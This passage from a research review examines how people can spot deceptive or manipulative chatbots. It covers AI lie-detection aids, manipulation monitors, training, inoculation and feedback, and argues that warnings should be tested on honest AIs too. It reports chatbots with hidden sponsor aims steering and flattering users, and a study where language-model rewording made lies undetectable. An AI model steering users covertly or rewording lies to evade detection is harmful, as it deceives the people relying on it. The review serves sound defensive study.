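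This made the accurate AI's help less useful. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen truth gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but participants who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76, so they would have done better by copying it. Participants who saw the inaccurate AI's verdicts scored 0.57, and that AI scored 0.54 alone, which is not a reliable difference.

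The more confident the AI's accusation was, the further people's judgments were from it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies, and that a confident accusation without reasons isn't enough to overcome the truth-default. The scale may explain part of this effect. The participants' slider started in the middle, and they could differ from a verdict near one end in only one direction, so even someone who ignored the AI would end up furthest from its most confident verdicts. People's greater reluctance to accept accusations is better evidence of a truth bias.

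People may be more willing to accept an accusation against a chatbot than against a person, because calling a machine a liar doesn't hurt anyone's reputation or cost a writer a bonus. Neither experiment tested this. DISARM's users did come to think worse of the chatbot, but DISARM's alerts showed the suspicious phrase and gave a reason, whereas Loconte's participants saw only a verdict and a level of confidence.

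A monitor that people trust could itself mislead them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their monitor as a second layer of persuasion on top of the chatbot's, and argue that independent auditors should examine both. They also want the monitor to run on the user's device, because it has to read every message. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to follow the steered recommendations more and report less manipulation. A company that collected such data from its monitor could work out which users are easiest to steer.

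## Training, and the difference between discernment and general distrust

A monitor has to read every message, and its user has to trust whoever built it. Training would let people judge messages themselves. Psychologists have long tried to teach people to catch human liars, and more recently to resist misinformation. Their results show that it is hard to make people better at telling true from false, rather than just more inclined to say "false".

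### Teaching people to catch liars

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained and untrained people. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Only 11 experiments reported truths and lies separately. In those, accuracy on lies rose by 0.42 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by a negligible 0.06.

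If training had only made people more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen about as much as their accuracy on lies rose. On average it didn't, so they seem to have learned something. But the results for truths varied widely, with significant losses in three experiments and significant gains in six. The effect also depended on which signs the trainers taught. Training in signs of lying improved accuracy only on lies. Training in signs of honesty, such as the rich detail of a real memory, raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 standard deviations and on lies by a barely reliable 0.25.

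Lessons about what people say worked best (effect size 0.65), while lessons about body language and voice had a small effect (0.28). Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect, though only four experiments tested sessions that short. Published experiments found larger benefits than unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so the benefit of training is probably a little smaller than the literature suggests.

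Some of the benefit of training may not come from what is taught. In 2005 Levine and colleagues suspected that any training makes people examine messages more critically, so they gave one group bogus training as a placebo. That group was the most accurate in the first experiment, but a second experiment didn't replicate this. They then recorded how the liars and truth-tellers on their own tapes differed, and taught people those differences. This training helped, as predicted, but people outside a laboratory can't study a liar's mannerisms in advance, knowing which statements are lies. They concluded that the effects of training are generally small and vary a lot from one message to the next.

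In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues also used a bogus control. The tool teaches people to recognise micro-expressions, which are fleeting movements of the face. Among 90 participants, those who trained with it were no better at detecting lies than the others.

### Using one good cue

The usual remedy has been to teach people more cues to deception. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a $900 million American programme taught airport security staff to screen passengers using 92 cues. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* that people should instead judge only how detailed a statement is, because most cues are nearly worthless and people combine them badly.

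In two of the nine studies, people read alibis by students who had either walked around a campus or staged the theft of an exam. Some readers judged honesty using any cue they liked, and their average ratings classified 50% to 52% of the alibis correctly. Others rated only the amount of detail, and their average ratings classified 65% to 67% correctly. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and believed anyone whose account they scored at six or more out of ten for detail. They recognised 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies. These rates give a d′ (a measure of discernment) of about 1.8, compared with about 0.2 for Bond and DePaulo's average judge.

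Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison between one cue and four with 549 new participants. With a fixed rule for turning scores into verdicts, people who used detail alone were right 67% of the time, almost exactly as in the original study. But people who used four cues were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% in the original. Without the rule, using detail alone was no better than using four cues. The replication therefore supports telling people to look at detail, but gives much weaker support to the idea that they do better by ignoring everything else.

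### What carries over to a machine

Lessons about eyes, hands and faces don't help in a text conversation. The detail cue doesn't transfer well either, even though it concerns words. It works because a liar describing something that never happened has no memory to draw on. A language model has no such memory whether its statement is true or false, and it can produce as much detail as anyone wants. Verschuere and colleagues tested the cue only on remembered events, with people told to lie by researchers, and they warn that liars with more at stake might add details. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that people's accuracy fell to chance once a language model had reworded the lies.

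So "attend to the content" is good advice about chatbots only if it means checking the claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about travel insurance can consider who gains if they buy the policy and look up the exclusions on the insurer's website. Neither step depends on how the answer sounds, so Levine's advice to weigh motives and check facts applies to machines as well as people.

Since nobody can check everything, Levine recommends being suspicious only in the right situations. A course on chatbots might therefore do more good by teaching people when to check an answer, such as when somebody profits from it, than by teaching them what a deceptive answer looks like.

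### Inoculation

Psychological inoculation is named after vaccination. William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that people who meet weak arguments against something they believe will better resist strong ones later. Recent versions apply this to manipulation techniques. A short video might teach people to recognise emotional language, and in the browser game *Bad News* players play a producer of misinformation. An equivalent for chatbots would show people a mild, harmless case of an assistant flattering a customer into a purchase.

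Early studies of such games reported that players rated false news as less reliable afterwards. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a signal detection method that, unlike d′, doesn't assume that people's impressions of true and false items follow normal curves with equal spread. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart after the game, but were more inclined to call everything false.

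Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this may be worse than no effect, because disbelieving the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects good evidence for a vaccine may not get vaccinated, while most people who wrongly blame phone masts for a disease do little about it.

Two years later, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or credulous overall.

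The larger analysis deserves more weight, but perhaps not as much as its size suggests. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of being false, pooling them wouldn't remove it. Stafford also points out that Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data in 2024, found more scepticism but no improvement in telling true from false.

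The choice of test items could explain much of the disagreement. People who have learned to spot scaremongering will do well on a test in which only the false stories are frightening. They will do worse if some true stories are frightening too.

### Spotting a technique and spotting a falsehood

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five experiments with 7,286 people that tested whether learning to spot manipulation also improves judgements of truth. Participants watched an inoculation video about emotionally manipulative language. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video made them better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at distinguishing true content from false. Their judgements of truth improved only if they also received an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether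 content is true. The researchers suggest that people on social media tend to overlook accuracy, so learning to spot manipulation doesn't make them ask whether something is true.

When a chatbot has a hidden aim, recognising its persuasion techniques may help users more than spotting lies, since Salvi's book assistants seldom needed to lie. But honest assistants also praise products and sympathise with users, so someone who has learned to treat warmth as a trick will catch more manipulative assistants but also reject more of the honest ones.

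Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to prevent that mistake. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of claims. The researchers taught people the groups in a briefing that included practice on three claims. Some versions of the briefing also included a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't by itself make a claim false.

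In the main experiment, 749 American adults each used a seven-point scale to rate how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones that GPT-4o had written. Guo and colleagues measured discernment as the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. The gap was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing, including the reminder, than with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a secondary measure, the probability of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which is just within the usual limit for statistical significance (p = 0.047).

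The briefing seems to have helped mainly with topics that people said they didn't know. The gap widened by 0.42 points on those topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points on familiar ones. That is promising for chatbots, because people often ask them about things they don't know. However, participants rated single written claims rather than having a conversation.

The briefing did not make people cynical. The average rating of true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, including a group that learned the strategies without the reminder. But the reminder mattered a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings and tested on claims about which it reported having no factual knowledge. Learning the strategies alone halved the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims as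 less believable. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. Anyone who gives a model a list of manipulative tricks so it can monitor chatbot conversations should therefore check how it treats honest replies.

### Practice with feedback

Inoculation games usually don't tell players whether they are judging real news correctly. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises that give players this feedback. In four experiments with *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*, the exercises improved discernment, mainly because players became better at recognising real news. Some of these researchers had also worked on the original games, and they treated the games' effect on judgements of real news and the fading of the benefit over time as problems to solve. Feedback should help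 with the first problem because it shows players when they have called a true story false.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback also works with chatbots. In their third experiment, the AI adviser had been either always right or always wrong before the last question. If we count refusing to follow the always-wrong adviser as a hit, and refusing to follow the always-right one as a false alarm, discernment (d′) was about 1.25 among people who had seen the correct answers. Among those who hadn't, it was about −0.25, which is compatible with no discernment. Response bias (c) was about −0.18 in both groups. Feedback apparently taught people which adviser to follow without making them more suspicious overall.

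That discernment is between advisers rather than individual statements, though, and it left people vulnerable when a previously accurate adviser was wrong. Practice would need to include an assistant that is reliable on most subjects and misleading on one.

Training for conversations with AI has mostly been brief, like the briefings in the AI Watchdog experiment, which didn't reliably reduce compliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged slightly more of the chatbot's manipulative replies (a correlation of 0.19), but followed the recommendations it steered them toward about as often as everyone else. Being good at spotting false news may not protect people much against a persuasive assistant, though this evidence is tentative because the correlations come from an exploratory analysis of 150 people.

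### A warning that halves everything

Suppose people follow 80% of an assistant's good advice and 60% of its bad advice, and a warning halves both figures. The table compares this warning with two others that reduce the influence of bad advice by the same amount. A hit means refusing bad advice, a false alarm means refusing good advice, and a right decision means following good advice or refusing bad advice. All figures are illustrative.

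| Warning | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ | c | Right decisions if 90% of advice is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 | 76% |
| Halves the influence of all advice | 40% | 30% | 0.27 | −0.39 | 43% |
| Adds suspicion only | 53% | 30% | 0.59 | −0.23 | 54% |
| Affects only bad advice | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | +0.16 | 79% |

A researcher who tested these three warnings only on bad advice would find that each cut the share people followed from 60% to 30%, and could truthfully report that each had halved the AI's harmful influence. But compared with no warning, the first leaves people much worse off and the third leaves them slightly better off. The first is even worse than added suspicion, because people who follow 40% of good advice and 30% of bad advice barely distinguish between the two.

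If 90 out of 100 pieces of advice are good, the warning that halves how often people follow any advice stops them following 36 good pieces and three bad ones. It would help overall only if a piece of bad advice did more than 12 times as much harm as a piece of good advice did good. That might be true of an investment scam. If harm and benefit were equal, the warning would help overall only where less than about 43% of the advice was good.

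There is some evidence that telling people a chatbot is an AI can make its honest advice less persuasive. In Ballot's experiment, a chatbot that argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs less, perhaps substantially less, when they knew it was an AI, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Suspicion is appropriate if it falls mainly on the advice that deserves it. To find out whether an intervention produces that kind of suspicion, researchers have to test it with honest and deceptive agents and report both d′ and c. If they measure belief shift instead of yes-or-no decisions, they can compare how much the intervention reduces each kind of agent's influence.

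### Which experiments included an honest AI

Most of the experiments on warnings and alerts did not meet this standard.

| Experiment | What it tested | Was there an honest or accurate AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | General and specific warnings | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label and intent disclosure | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Labels on a flattering chatbot | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Yes, but nobody saw the warning with it |
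| Smith and colleagues (DISARM) | Tags on manipulative replies | No |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues (AI Watchdog) | Briefings and live alerts | Only as ordinary replies from the steering assistant |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations and links to sources | Yes, half the answers were right |
| Jones and colleagues | Feedback on an adviser's answers | Yes |

The experiments without an honest AI show that people can become harder to steer, but not whether the same people would also have resisted good advice. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced an AI's political influence by about half, as the warning in the example would. Orchinik and Rand recognise the problem and call for research on reducing the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

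The finding that general trust in AI hardly fell doesn't settle the question, because what people say about an AI can differ from how they act on its advice. Jones's participants often followed an AI they had rated as unreliable. People could also report trusting AI as much as before but resist whatever the next chatbot tells them.

AI Watchdog comes closer, because most of the assistant's replies were ordinary help and the dog sometimes barked at them by mistake. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only with the steered recommendations, so their results don't show whether a mistaken bark discouraged people from following a good recommendation. They cite an evaluation of another kind of live monitor, which made people better at telling true from false but could also turn them away from accurate content when the monitor was wrong.

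The two interventions tested on both kinds of answer gave people evidence about the answers themselves. Links to sources in Kim's experiment and feedback in Jones's both raised d′. The AIs in these experiments made mistakes but weren't serving a sponsor's interests, and feedback is often unavailable when people need advice. Even so, both results favour helping people check answers over telling them to be careful.

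An existing experimental design could test a warning properly. Costello and colleagues had the same model argue for conspiracy theories with some people and against them with others, and it moved beliefs by similar amounts in both directions. Researchers could repeat this and show half of each group Orchinik and Rand's warning. If the warning halved the change in belief in both directions, it would have prevented about as much correction as deception.

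The main obstacle is probably the number of participants needed. Showing that a warning reduces bad influence by, say, five points more than it reduces good influence takes about four times as many people as showing that it reduces bad influence by five points. Four times the sample of Orchinik and Rand's second experiment would be nearly 5,000 people.
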